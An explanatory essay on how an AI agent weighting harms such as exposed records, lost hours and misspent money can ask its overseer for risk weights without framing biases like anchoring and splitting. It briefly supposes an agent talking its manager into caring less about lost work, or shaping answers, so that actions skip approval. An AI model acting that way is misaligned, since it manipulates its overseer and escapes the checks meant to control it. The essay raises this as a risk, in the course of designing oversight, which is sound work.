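# How an AI agent can ask its overseers which risks matter most without biasing their answers

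## Risk weights and how an agent uses them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as editing files, sending mail and making payments to reach a goal someone has given it. Some of those actions can do harm, and people differ over which harms are worst. One firm would rather lose a week of work than let a customer's address leak, while another that holds little sensitive data and has a deadline on Friday would rather risk the leak. An agent therefore needs to know how its overseer ranks the harms it might cause. The overseer is the person who is responsible for what the agent does and can approve, refuse or correct its actions. The obvious way to learn the overseer's ranking is elicitation, which means learning someone's preferences by asking questions or observing choices.

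Decision analysts have been asking people which considerations matter most for half a century, usually to help governments and companies choose between options with several merits and faults. Psychologists have shown for about as long that the answers shift easily with the format, wording and order of the questions. An agent that asks badly may mistake an effect of its own questions for the overseer's priorities. How much that matters depends on what the agent does with the answers.

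### The loss score

For example, an AI agent might handle files, mail and purchases for a small firm, with the office manager overseeing it. The manager is concerned about three kinds of harm: exposed customer records, lost hours of work and misspent money. Each is a risk attribute, meaning a kind of harm with a scale to measure it. Each attribute also has a range, which runs from the best to the worst level considered in the decision. Here the ranges are 0 to 1,000 records, 0 to 40 hours and $0 to $2,000.

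Before it acts, the agent estimates the expected harm on each attribute, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. It then works out a loss score:

L = w₁ × (x₁ / r₁) + w₂ × (x₂ / r₂) + w₃ × (x₃ / r₃)

In this formula x is the expected harm, r is the length of the range, and w is the weight, the share of the total loss score assigned to moving that attribute across its whole range. Suppose the manager's answers give weights of 0.5 for records, 0.3 for hours and 0.2 for money. The weights sum to 1, so L runs from 0, when the agent expects no harm, to 1, when every harm is certain to reach its worst level. The agent must ask before it acts if the score is above the approval threshold, which here is 0.10.

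Now the agent proposes to move the firm's client archive to a new storage service. It estimates a 2% chance that a wrong sharing setting will expose all 1,000 records, a 25% chance that broken links will take up a full 40 hours of staff time, and a 10% chance that the $2,000 subscription will be useless.

| Risk attribute | Range | Expected harm | Share of range | Weight | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
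| Customer records exposed | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Hours of work lost | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Money misspent | $2,000 | $200 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Total | | | | | 0.105 |

The total is just above 0.10, so the agent asks. If the manager's answers had been 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, the same archive move would have scored 0.098, and the agent would have gone ahead without telling anyone. A shift of three points out of a hundred from hours to records decides whether a human sees the action first, and a small change in how the agent asks its questions could easily produce a shift of that size.

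The formula also separates the agent's predictions from the manager's values. The expected harms are predictions, and their accuracy doesn't depend on what the manager thinks. The weights come from the manager's values, so the agent can't learn them from data about storage services.

### What a weight means

Dividing each weight by its range gives a loss of 0.0005 per record, 0.0075 per hour and 0.0001 per dollar. One lost hour is therefore as bad as 15 exposed records or $75 misspent, and one exposed record is as bad as $5 misspent. Once the ranges are fixed, the weights contain only these exchange rates. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off the same way, as how much more of one objective makes up for less of another.

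Stating a weight as a rate of exchange lets the manager check it. Half of the total score sounds generous for customer privacy, but the equivalent $5 a record may not. If the manager thinks $50 is closer to right and still values an hour at $75, the weights have to change to roughly 0.91 for records, 0.05 for hours and 0.04 for money.

The threshold then has to change too, or the agent can end up asking less often about the harm its overseer has just said is worse. Under the original weights, a score of 0.10 is equivalent to $1,000 of misspent money. Under the revised ones it is equivalent to $5,500, because the worst case now contains a much larger loss. The expected harm of the archive move has risen from $1,050 to $1,950 in the manager's own terms, yet the move would score only about 0.035 and go ahead without the manager seeing it. To keep the old standard of $1,000, the manager would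 have to lower the threshold to about 0.018.

A weight depends on the amounts at stake, not just on importance in general. If a manager says that privacy matters more than money, an agent can't derive a weight from the remark, however sincere, because it mentions no amounts. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, observed that people readily call health more important than money while paying little attention to how much of each is at stake. In *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), the UK government tells its analysts that they must not derive weights from relative importance alone, giving the example of a family buying a car. Safety is important to the family, but if every car on their list is about equally safe, it should get a small weight because it doesn't help them choose between the cars.

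The same thing happens in the office. If the agent can reach only ten customer records instead of a thousand, the worst possible exposure costs $50 at $5 a record, compared with $3,000 for the hours and $2,000 for the money. The correct weight for records then falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, even though the manager's values have not changed. People who rate importance directly often fail to make this adjustment.

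### What adding the terms assumes

Harms should be added together only if the badness of one does not depend on the level of another. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, set out the two conditions that decision theory requires. Mutual preferential independence means that preferences over any group of attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. In the office, for example, how the manager trades records against hours must not change with the amount of money already misspent. Difference independence means that a given step on one attribute, say from zero to ten lost hours, matters equally at every level of the other attributes.

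This can fail when one harm makes another worse. The staff who lose ten hours to broken links may be the same people who would have to warn customers after a leak. The lost hours are a nuisance if no records are exposed, but if 500 are exposed, nobody warns the customers during those hours. If the agent asked how bad ten lost hours would be, the manager would reasonably reply that it depends, and the UK guidance treats "it depends on" as a sign that two criteria are interdependent. Sometimes the firm can solve this with a better list of attributes, such as one that counts delay in warning customers as a separate harm. Otherwise the formula needs an extra term for the combination, and the agent needs to ask extra questions to estimate it.

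Harms that merely tend to occur together are less of a worry. A break-in may both leak records and set work back a week, but the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values whether or not its parts are correlated. The score stays correct as long as having both harms is exactly as bad as the sum of how bad each would be alone.

Dividing by the range also assumes that badness rises in a straight line. The general model that Sun and colleagues describe applies a value function to each level. This function is a curve that shows how much each step along the scale matters, and a straight line is its simplest case. The UK government accepts straight lines in the light version of its method and recommends curves where, for instance, returns diminish. A curve seems to suit exposed records, since the first one may already oblige the firm to investigate and notify. If badness grows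 with the square root of the share of the range, an action that is certain to expose 20 records has a contribution from records of 0.5 × √0.02, or about 0.071, compared with 0.010 under the straight line. Adding the archive move's contributions from hours and money would bring the total to 0.166.

Expected harm also leaves out people's attitudes to risk. If harm is scored in proportion to the number of records exposed, a 2% chance of exposing all 1,000 scores the same as the certain exposure of 20, but many managers would prefer one to the other. In Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán point out that people differ, sometimes greatly, in how they regard gambles with a wide spread of outcomes. They argue that an agent must match its user's attitude to act in ways the user would approve of. The office agent's score is risk-neutral for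 every user. For a manager who dreads rare disasters, the agent needs either a different formula or a separate rule for actions with a small chance of a very large loss.

An overseer may also refuse to trade off some harms at all. The threshold of 0.10 lets the agent risk up to 200 records, a little over 13 hours or $1,000 without asking, if only one of these is at stake. The figure for records will alarm many managers, and adjusting the weight is a clumsy fix. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sensibly lets a policy forbid an agent to send personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, and reserves the risk score for deciding whether an otherwise permitted action needs an extra approval or closer logging. The office agent would check the fixed rules first and compute L only for actions they allow.

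### Weights in working systems

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says it is impractical at scale for an agent to avoid this arithmetic by asking about everything. IMDA ties an action's risk to the scope of what the agent can do, how reversible the action is and how much autonomy the agent has. It reserves human approval for significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, including deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. IMDA also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust what the system proposes, and wants organisations to audit whether human oversight still works.

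Triggers like these can handle many cases without any weights. A payment limit, for example, needs only one number. But the archive move in the office example involves a modest payment, a small chance of a leak and a fair chance of a wasted week, and it could easily fall under every limit if each is checked separately. Someone has to say how to combine these risks. The calculation should also include reversibility, which affects the expected harm in the office example. Recovering a deleted folder takes a few minutes with a backup and may take days without one.

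*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a general framework for combining an agent's risk scores. A language model gives an action a risk score from 0 to 1 on each of several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, in every context where the dimension applies. The framework averages the scores within each dimension, takes a weighted average across the dimensions, and rescales the result to 100. In the sample settings, actions that score under 30 go ahead automatically, those from 30 to 60 need some safeguard, and those above 60 go to a human. In the paper's worked example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted site. The action scores 58, mostly because of consent and autonomy, so the agent pauses to confirm the user's email address and identity.

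The arithmetic is the same as the office agent's, but Satta Chiris and Mishra define a weight as "relative importance", and the scores from 0 to 1 have no stated endpoints in records, hours or dollars. A privacy score of 1 might stand for one leaked address or a whole database. An operator who gives privacy twice the weight of reversibility has therefore not specified how much of one to trade for the other, and two operators who choose the same weight may mean different things by it. The thresholds have the same problem. The archive move, at 0.105, would be 10.5 on the AURA scale, well within the band for automatic approval, and the two numbers don't show which cut-off is too lax.

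AURA offers several ways to set the weights. They can all be equal, or each can be proportional to the number of contexts in which its dimension appears, which would let a weight grow just because someone described the contexts more finely. When the system detects uncertainty, it can also ask the human operator open-ended questions, including some about weighting priorities. The risk score then depends directly on the operator's answers, and so on any effect the wording of the questions has on them.

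*When Not to Automate* (2026), from Santander's AI Lab, also relies on weights. It scores job roles, where AURA scores an agent's actions, to decide which roles a financial firm should keep under human supervision. A role first has to stay within a limit of 0.70 on each of four risk dimensions. The scheme then combines the four scores with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15, and a role with a total of 0.60 or more goes to a mixed arrangement of people and software. The weighted sum is there to catch roles such as one that scores 0.65 on all four dimensions, which is within every separate limit but too high in total. Internal experts agreed on the weights, and the paper describes their ordering as an editorial choice, since no regulator ranks these risks at that level of detail. Other firms will also have to get their weights from people, because there is no table of correct ones to look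 up.

### Why an overseer's answer may change

The manager may not have had the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in mind before the agent asked for them, however carefully it asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct a preference while they are answering, instead of recalling one from memory.

The best-known evidence that the form of a question can reverse people's preferences comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets with chips worth 25 cents each. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each has an expected value of nine chips. When asked to choose between the bets, people split about evenly.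 When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

The economists Grether and Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by designing their experiment around 13 possible objections and adding special incentives, but still found the reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This limits the finding, but it probably doesn't help the office manager much. Leaks are rare, so managers get little feedback on how bad they are, and few have ever had to say how many exposed records equal a lost afternoon. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences especially when decisions are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Managers may or may not have a true weight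 that a question could distort.

Suppose the manager's answers give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in March, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in April. The archive move's score drops from 0.105 to 0.082, and the agent no longer asks about it. The agent cannot tell from the numbers alone why the weights changed, and it should respond differently depending on the cause.

The error in an overseer's stated risk weight may be random. People rarely give identical answers when asked the same question twice in the same way, and their answers fall on both sides of the true weight. Averaging reduces this error. If single answers about the weight on hours are typically off by 0.06, the average of nine independent answers is typically off by 0.02.

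It may be systematic bias, where an irrelevant feature of the question pushes answers in one direction. Averaging doesn't remove this bias. If a question adds 0.05 to the weight on records, the average of nine answers will also be 0.05 too high, and it will look misleadingly precise. The casino bets showed this kind of bias. If the gamblers had merely been careless, people who chose the long shot should have priced the safer bet higher about as often as people who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher. The published percentages imply that only around one in nine of those who chose the long shot did so. Values usually have no correct figure to compare an answer against, so, as Sun and colleagues explain, most studies of bias in these methods look for systematic inconsistencies between a person's own answers.

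The manager may instead have changed their mind. Perhaps a competitor's leak was in the news, or the March answers looked wrong once the manager saw that they implied a customer record was worth $5. A revised answer can be better than the original. Baron describes work on health in which he and his colleagues showed people the inconsistencies in their judgments and asked them to resolve them. The participants raised no serious objection, and different ways of measuring their values agreed more often afterwards. If the April figures reflect this kind of revision, the agent should drop the March weights. Averaging the two months would give 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, and the manager has never held those priorities.

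## Deciding what counts as a distortion

Suppose the agent uses an on-screen slider to ask the office manager, twice in one afternoon, how much weight to put on lost work. The first time, the slider starts at 0.40 and the manager moves it to 0.30. The second time, it starts at 0.10 and the manager moves it to 0.20, though nothing about the firm has changed. The two versions of the form are different frames, which are ways of presenting a question that don't change any facts relevant to the answer. The slider's starting position is an anchor, a starting value or reference point that pulls answers towards it.

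If records and money keep their proportions of five to two, the archive move scores 0.105 with the first weight and 0.084 with the second, so the agent asks for approval in one case and goes ahead in the other. Correcting the answers for bias requires a standard, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Burrows and Brown (1991), in *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, compared psychologists, survey researchers, decision analysts and economists, and found that these disciplines start from different beliefs about whether people can formulate values at all, and often reach different conclusions as a result.

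### Anchoring with and without a true value

A factual estimate can be judged against the true value, which is easy to find. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which McElroy and Dowd asked people to estimate the length of the Mississippi. One group first saw "more than 200 miles" and a second group saw "less than 20,000 miles". Their average estimates were about 699 and 10,021 miles, respectively. Because the river is known to be roughly 2,300 miles long, each group's error can be measured without comparing it to the other group. The first group's average was about 1,600 miles too low, and the second group's was about 7,700 miles too high.

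The agent can check some of the manager's answers against what later happens. If the manager predicts that broken links will take 40 hours to repair and the staff need 12, the prediction was 28 hours too high. But no later event will show the correct weight on lost work. The agent knows only that 0.30 and 0.20 differ by 0.10 and that the slider probably caused the difference.

The agent has found incoherence, meaning that the answers break a rule they ought to obey. Under this rule, which Slovic calls invariance, a preference should not depend on how someone describes the options or on the method of asking. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which a roll of the dice influenced legal professionals' sentencing decisions. We can recognize that influence as a distortion without knowing the right sentence, because the dice had no bearing on the case.

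When two answers conflict, that alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced nearly two-thirds of preference reversals like those in the casino to "overpricing" of the long shot. People set a price on the bet, but would have taken that sum over the bet if offered a direct choice. Slovic warns that "overpricing" means only that the price and the choice disagree, not that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake.

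Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting a task with known weights. According to Sun and colleagues, Rezaei did this in 2021 and found that two common rating methods overweighted the less important attributes and underweighted the more important ones. This is useful evidence about the methods, but using it to correct the manager's answers assumes that the manager has true weights that the methods measure incorrectly.

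### Stable weights, badly measured

Many researchers do assume this. On their view, the manager has a weight for lost work before the agent asks about it, and the agent's form measures that weight poorly. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter on measuring unstable values, describes it as an article of faith in the field that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, though perhaps not in numbers or even words, and that careful questioning can bring them out without adding anything.

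Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, report a result that gives this view some support, although they reject it. Respondents compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society and stated how many times more or less serious each death was. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The two groups gave almost the same multipliers, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 34 causes. People making up their answers from nothing would be unlikely to agree so closely. Preference reversals also disappear in markets with feedback and penalties, which suggests that some preferences become stable under the right conditions.

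The dollar values in the same study were far less stable than the multipliers. The average multiplier for a death caused by alcohol was 0.91 in one group and 0.89 in the other, which implies a loss of $910,000 in the first and $8,900 in the second. The respondents compared causes of death consistently, but apparently had no steady sense of what a death is worth in money. A weight on lost work compares it with a different kind of harm, so it resembles the unstable dollar values more than the stable multipliers.

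If the manager does have a stable weight, at least one of the two slider answers is wrong and the agent should estimate the error. A simple model of anchoring puts each answer a fraction k of the way from the true weight w to the anchor a:

stated weight = w + k × (a − w)

If k is the same for both sliders, the answers 0.30 and 0.20 give k = 1/3 and w = 0.25. The archive move then scores 0.095 and goes ahead. But the same answers fit a true weight of 0.20 if the high slider pulled the manager halfway and the low one had no effect, or a true weight of 0.30 if only the low slider had an effect. The agent can't choose among these weights without outside evidence of how strongly each slider affects the manager's answer.

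### Nothing to measure until someone asks

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised a more basic doubt in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* The argument starts from the premise that a person could face far too many trade-offs to have settled them all in advance. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, conclude that people must construct specific preferences from more basic values. For the manager, the basic values might be concern for the staff's time and the customers' trust.

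Gregory and colleagues arrange goods by how much experience people have of buying them. People can price groceries fairly easily, but cars and houses are harder, and for clean air or an endangered species the link between value and money may not exist. Exposed customer records probably belong near clean air and endangered species on this scale, while wasted subscriptions are closer to groceries.

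A manager with no stored weight can still make mistakes. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides any valuation into four parts: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more general values, and expressing the value publicly. A manager who thinks "hours lost" includes time when the staff would have been idle has misunderstood a term, and one who drags the slider to the wrong end has failed to express a value. Anyone would count both as errors. The dispute is about the third part, where the manager works out the value and may have no earlier answer to get wrong. *Knowing What You Want* warns that a method of asking can shape this step by hinting that one response is correct, or can make an opinion look clearer than it is.

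One objection is that if there is nothing to distort, the agent may as well build whichever weight suits it. Slovic discusses a similar worry about doctors, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If a doctor's way of explaining the options helps to form the patient's preferences, then letting the patient decide does not free the doctor from responsibility for the decision. MacLean thinks doctors should shape preferences consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple guidelines. Gregory and colleagues answer the objection by judging the procedure rather than the result. They want designers of value surveys to work as "architects" who build a defensible value, where others have seen themselves as archaeologists uncovering one, and they list criteria for a good procedure.

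On this view, the agent should conclude that the manager does not yet have a weight for lost work. It should show the manager what each of the two answers implies rather than average them to 0.25, since both are only first drafts. At 0.30, a lost hour is as bad as $75 or 15 exposed records, and at 0.20 it is as bad as about $44 or 9 records. The manager can then work out an answer, and until they have one, the agent should send the archive move to them for approval.

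### Only what survives a change of frame

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) work only with choices and set aside the manager's mental state. They describe each choice situation by the available options and an "ancillary condition", a feature that may affect the choice but that a planner should ignore when judging the options. Examples include the order of presentation, the default option and exposure to an anchor. One option is unambiguously chosen over a second if the person never picks the second when both are available, under any ancillary condition.

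Bernheim and Rangel prove that these comparisons never form a circle, however erratic the person's choices are. So a planner who follows the comparisons can't move someone from A to B to C and back to A while counting every step as an improvement. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that settles more comparisons will sometimes overrule what the person chose.

They analyze a model much like the slider case, in which an anchor changes the weight a person puts on one of two goods. One combination of the goods counts as better than another only if it is better at both the lowest and the highest weight an anchor can produce. For the manager, those weights are 0.20 and 0.30. Paying $30 to save an hour of work is worthwhile at both weights, and paying $100 is worthwhile at neither. Paying $60 is worthwhile at only one, so the manager's answers give no guidance. The agent should record the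 weight as a range from 0.20 to 0.30. The archive move crosses the threshold at a weight of about 0.276, which is inside the range, so it remains unresolved.

Bernheim and Rangel offer a test for which features count as ancillary, and it suits an agent acting on someone's behalf. They ask whether the feature would still be there if another person made the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it. Hours lost in the week before a tax deadline still fall in that week if the agent decides, so the deadline is part of the harm. The position of the slider is ancillary because it was only part of how the manager answered.

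Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, extend the idea to groups in which each person answers in only one frame. In their example, 40% of a company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40% who opted in would have agreed either way and the 35% who opted out would have refused either way, because both groups went against the default. The other 25% follow the default. Among the consistent 75%, about 53% (40/75) want to allow the use.

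The calculation doesn't show what the remaining 25% want, and the office manager is in their position. Goldin and Reck suggest predicting the preferences of inconsistent people from those of similar people who answered consistently, but this can go wrong if the two groups want different things. In data on company pension plans, they found that how strongly the default affected employees was related to whether they wanted to join.

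Agreement across frames does not guarantee a correct answer either. In Goldin and Reck's example, impatient people choose between a small payment now and a larger one later. If the experimenter varies only the default, some people will take the early payment every time, even though it is a mistake by their own long-run standards. Widening the set of frames could expose such errors, but fewer choices would stay the same across all of them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices from every conceivable situation might be useless as a guide, and they allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. To do that, an analyst needs a way to identify manipulation that doesn't come from the choices themselves.

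### What the manager would endorse on reflection

Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that demanding agreement can also prevent an AI system from doing much. They discuss a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to accept a system's policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Doing nothing always passes this test, and often little else does. An office agent built on the same principle would refer almost everything to the manager.

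Kanwal and Tran start from the claim that an AI system can't avoid influencing the people it serves, and that influence is not bad in itself. Even asking for a preference helps to form it. They therefore ask which changes are acceptable, and propose five constraints. The system should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against their deeper values. The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. There should be limits on how far and how fast the system shifts their preferences. It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

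To apply the limit on influence, the agent has to compare the manager's preferences with the ones the manager would have had under some baseline treatment. Suppose a plain form with no starting value would have produced a weight of 0.24. The high slider then moved the manager's weight by 0.06 and the low one by 0.04, so a limit of 0.05 would rule out only the high slider. Kanwal and Tran leave both the limit and the baseline open. They suggest the right baseline depends on the setting, and for a teaching system it might be a human tutor.

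This view fits cases where people correct themselves, as the participants in Baron's health studies did. Few people would call their revised answers distorted. The agent should therefore show the manager both slider answers, explain that the starting positions differed, and ask which weight they would stand by. If the manager settles on 0.22 because most lost hours fall in the quiet season, the agent should use 0.22, even though neither starting position produced it.

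Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences a person has after the system has influenced them, so an agent that talked the manager into caring less about lost work could win sincere approval for having done so. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the learner's control fix its target, but the agent can influence the manager's later approval. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on the baseline someone chooses. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that alignment remains "underdetermined" until someone decides which changes in a person's preferences count as improvements.

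### A working rule

People who hold these four views could largely agree on how the agent should behave. If a logically irrelevant feature of a question changes the answer, the agent should remove the difference or report it. It should let new facts and reflection change the answer. Those who believe in stable weights would accept this rule because it reduces measurement error. Gregory and colleagues already list excluding irrelevancies among their criteria for constructing a value. Bernheim and Rangel's method reports the range of answers that irrelevant features produce. Few managers, on reflection, would want their priorities to depend on where a slider started.

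In the office, the agent would first try a form with no starting value. If the answers still differed between frames, it would keep both and compute the score with each. An action that scored below 0.10 with both answers could go ahead, and one that scored above 0.10 with both would need approval as usual. The archive move scores below 0.10 with one answer and above it with the other, so the agent would ask the manager and explain that the result depends on how it had put the question. It would also note what happened between any two answers, so that it could tell whether the manager had changed their mind or was responding to a different form of the question.

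The views still disagree about what to do when a difference between answers persists. Someone who believes in a stable weight, and has evidence that the two sliders shift answers by the same amount, would use the midpoint, 0.25, and let the archive move proceed. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, there is no reason to prefer the midpoint to any other weight in the range. If the answers agree in every frame, the matter is settled under that criterion, while the other three views leave room for doubt.

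People can also disagree about what is irrelevant. Gregory and colleagues suspect that how much people would pay to restore a damaged habitat depends on who damaged it. A survey meant to predict a public vote on the project should take blame into account, but blame is legally irrelevant to the value of the damage. In the office, the manager may weight an hour lost to the agent's own mistake more heavily than an hour lost to a supplier's. Whether the agent should count that difference depends on what the manager wants the approval threshold to do.

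New facts are also hard to classify, because someone has to choose which ones to mention. Suppose the agent truthfully tells the manager that most lost hours fall in the quiet season, and the manager lowers the weight from 0.30 to 0.20. The rule permits this change, and the lower weight lets the agent act without approval more often. Under Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, the change could still count against the agent, since it chose which fact to mention. Someone who believes in stable weights might welcome the correction if the fact was accurate. But the manager might well go back to 0.30 on hearing that the quiet season ends next week.

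## Listing the risks and stating their ranges

Before the agent asks the manager for any weights, someone has to list the harms and set the range of each scale, which already involves choosing which facts the manager sees. Both jobs look clerical, so a busy manager may leave them to the agent. But people tend to give a harm more weight when the list splits it into parts, and they tend to adjust their weights too little when the ranges change.

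### Harms missing from the list

Any harm that isn't on the list adds nothing to the loss score, L. The manager named records, hours and money, but the agent also sends mail in the firm's name, and a rude reply to the firm's largest client would not raise L.

Gaps like this are common. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which people asked to state their objectives for a decision typically produced about half as many as they could recognize as relevant on a list. Many analysts therefore prompt their clients with a general checklist. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) also recommends consulting groups of people and asking about extreme or unusual scenarios.

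An agent can build a checklist from its own permissions. If it can read files, send mail and make payments, it can ask the manager what might go wrong with each. Morton and Fasolo call a similar approach "bottom-up", because it starts from the available options and works towards general aims. They suspect it produces lists that fit the problem at hand but don't carry over to new ones. If so, the agent should go through the list again whenever the firm gives it a new permission. A top-down list, which starts from a broad aim such as keeping customers' trust, may last longer but is harder to connect to a particular action.

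Prompting makes the list longer and more detailed, and the amount of detail affects the weights.

### Dividing one harm into two

Suppose the agent replaces "customer records exposed" with two lines, "contact details exposed" and "order histories exposed". The possible leak is the same, so the overseers' two new weights should add up to the old one, but they will probably add up to more. This is the splitting bias: people tend to give a risk more total weight when it is listed as several separate risks.

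In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, split into three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives split into more attributes received significantly more weight under several weighting techniques. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues think an objective comes to mind more easily when the list spells it out.

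Later studies found an effect in the same direction. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, found five experiments on splitting, all of which reported a difference between the split and unsplit weights. But Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. An average can shift because everyone's weights change a little or because a few people answer almost at random. Pöyhönen then took part in an experiment that looked at individuals, and reports in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) that individuals' weights did change with the structure of the list.

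Pöyhönen traces the change to the numbers people like to use. People often give ratings that express little more than a ranking, and the analyst then rescales the ratings to sum to 1. For example, the manager might rate records at 100, hours at 60 and money at 40, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When records are split into two kinds, their ratings should add up to 100. If the manager instead rates them 100 and 80, because they are still the two worst items on the page, and doesn't change the other ratings, records receive 180 of 280 points and their total weight rises from 0.5 to 0.64.

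Warning people about the bias doesn't reliably remove it. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested instruction and training with local residents and university students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues cite it as one of two studies in which the bias appeared despite instructions to avoid it. They add that some students treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to minimize the bias. Pöyhönen is more hopeful and reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the method showed less bias. An agent could reasonably explain the bias to the manager, but it shouldn't assume the explanation has worked.

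### The pull towards equal shares

People may also give different harms similar weights just because the harms appear side by side, which is called the equalizing bias. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) compared five weighting methods among 146 university students choosing a mode of public transport. The bias was weaker in the analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method, which both compare attributes in pairs. It was stronger in point allocation, SMART (a direct rating method) and swing weighting, where people rate how much it matters to move each attribute from its worst level to its best. Grouping the attributes reduced the bias in all five methods.

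Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer one explanation for both biases. They suppose that people begin by giving every attribute in a group the same weight, then adjust towards their real priorities but stop too soon. To test this, they asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic effects of different ways to expand the power system. Each employee weighted the attributes once in a single list and once in groups, and the answers fitted the explanation.

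A simplified version lets the manager stop exactly halfway:

stated weight = 0.5 × equal share + 0.5 × true weight

With three harms, the equal share is 1/3, and true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 come out as 0.417, 0.317 and 0.267. If the agent splits the first harm, records, into two lines with true weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the equal share falls to 1/4. The two lines receive 0.275 and 0.225, so the split raises the total weight for records from 0.417 to 0.5, although the manager's priorities haven't changed.

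The total of 0.5 happens to equal the true weight, because the extra line offsets the pull towards equality. One more line would make the total too high. Grouping also changes the equal share. If the manager first compares records with "costs to the firm", and then divides the costs between hours and money, the equal share for records is one half. The table shows how each layout affects the archive move from the earlier example, assuming that a leak would expose every kind of record in the same proportion.

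| Layout of the list | Records (total) | Hours | Money | Score of the archive move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.105 |
| Three separate harms | 0.417 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.114 |
| Records split into two lines | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.101 |
| Records split into three lines | 0.550 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.094 |
| Hours and money grouped as costs | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.101 |

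With three lines for records, the archive move's score falls below the threshold of 0.10, and the move goes ahead without approval. The score falls because most of it comes from lost hours, which now carry less weight. An agent might well add these lines to take privacy more seriously, but it would then stop asking about an action that could expose every record the firm holds.

The factor of one half is only an illustration. The pull will differ between people and between forms, and some people may not start from equal shares. Models of this kind also describe other judgments. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) treat an expert's stated probability as a mixture of the underlying probability, the way the survey divides the possibilities, and the expert's answers to earlier questions.

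### Weights in 61 real decisions

Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical decisions. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in practice by collecting 230 sets of weights, usually from stakeholders or experts, from 61 environmental and energy cases in 25 countries. The most common topics were water management and energy planning.

Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of the equalizing bias. In 96 sets of weights with two to four main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. The lowest was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of the sets. This rules out people simply giving everything the same weight, but they may still have been pulled partway towards equal weights. Under the simplified model, someone who stops halfway can't give any item on a list of three a weight below 0.167, so a pull that strong looks unlikely for most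 of these participants. A weaker pull would fit the figures. Marttunen and colleagues suggest that the bias may be stronger in people with little interest in the decision and no clear preferences, which could describe many students in experiments, or a manager filling in a form between meetings.

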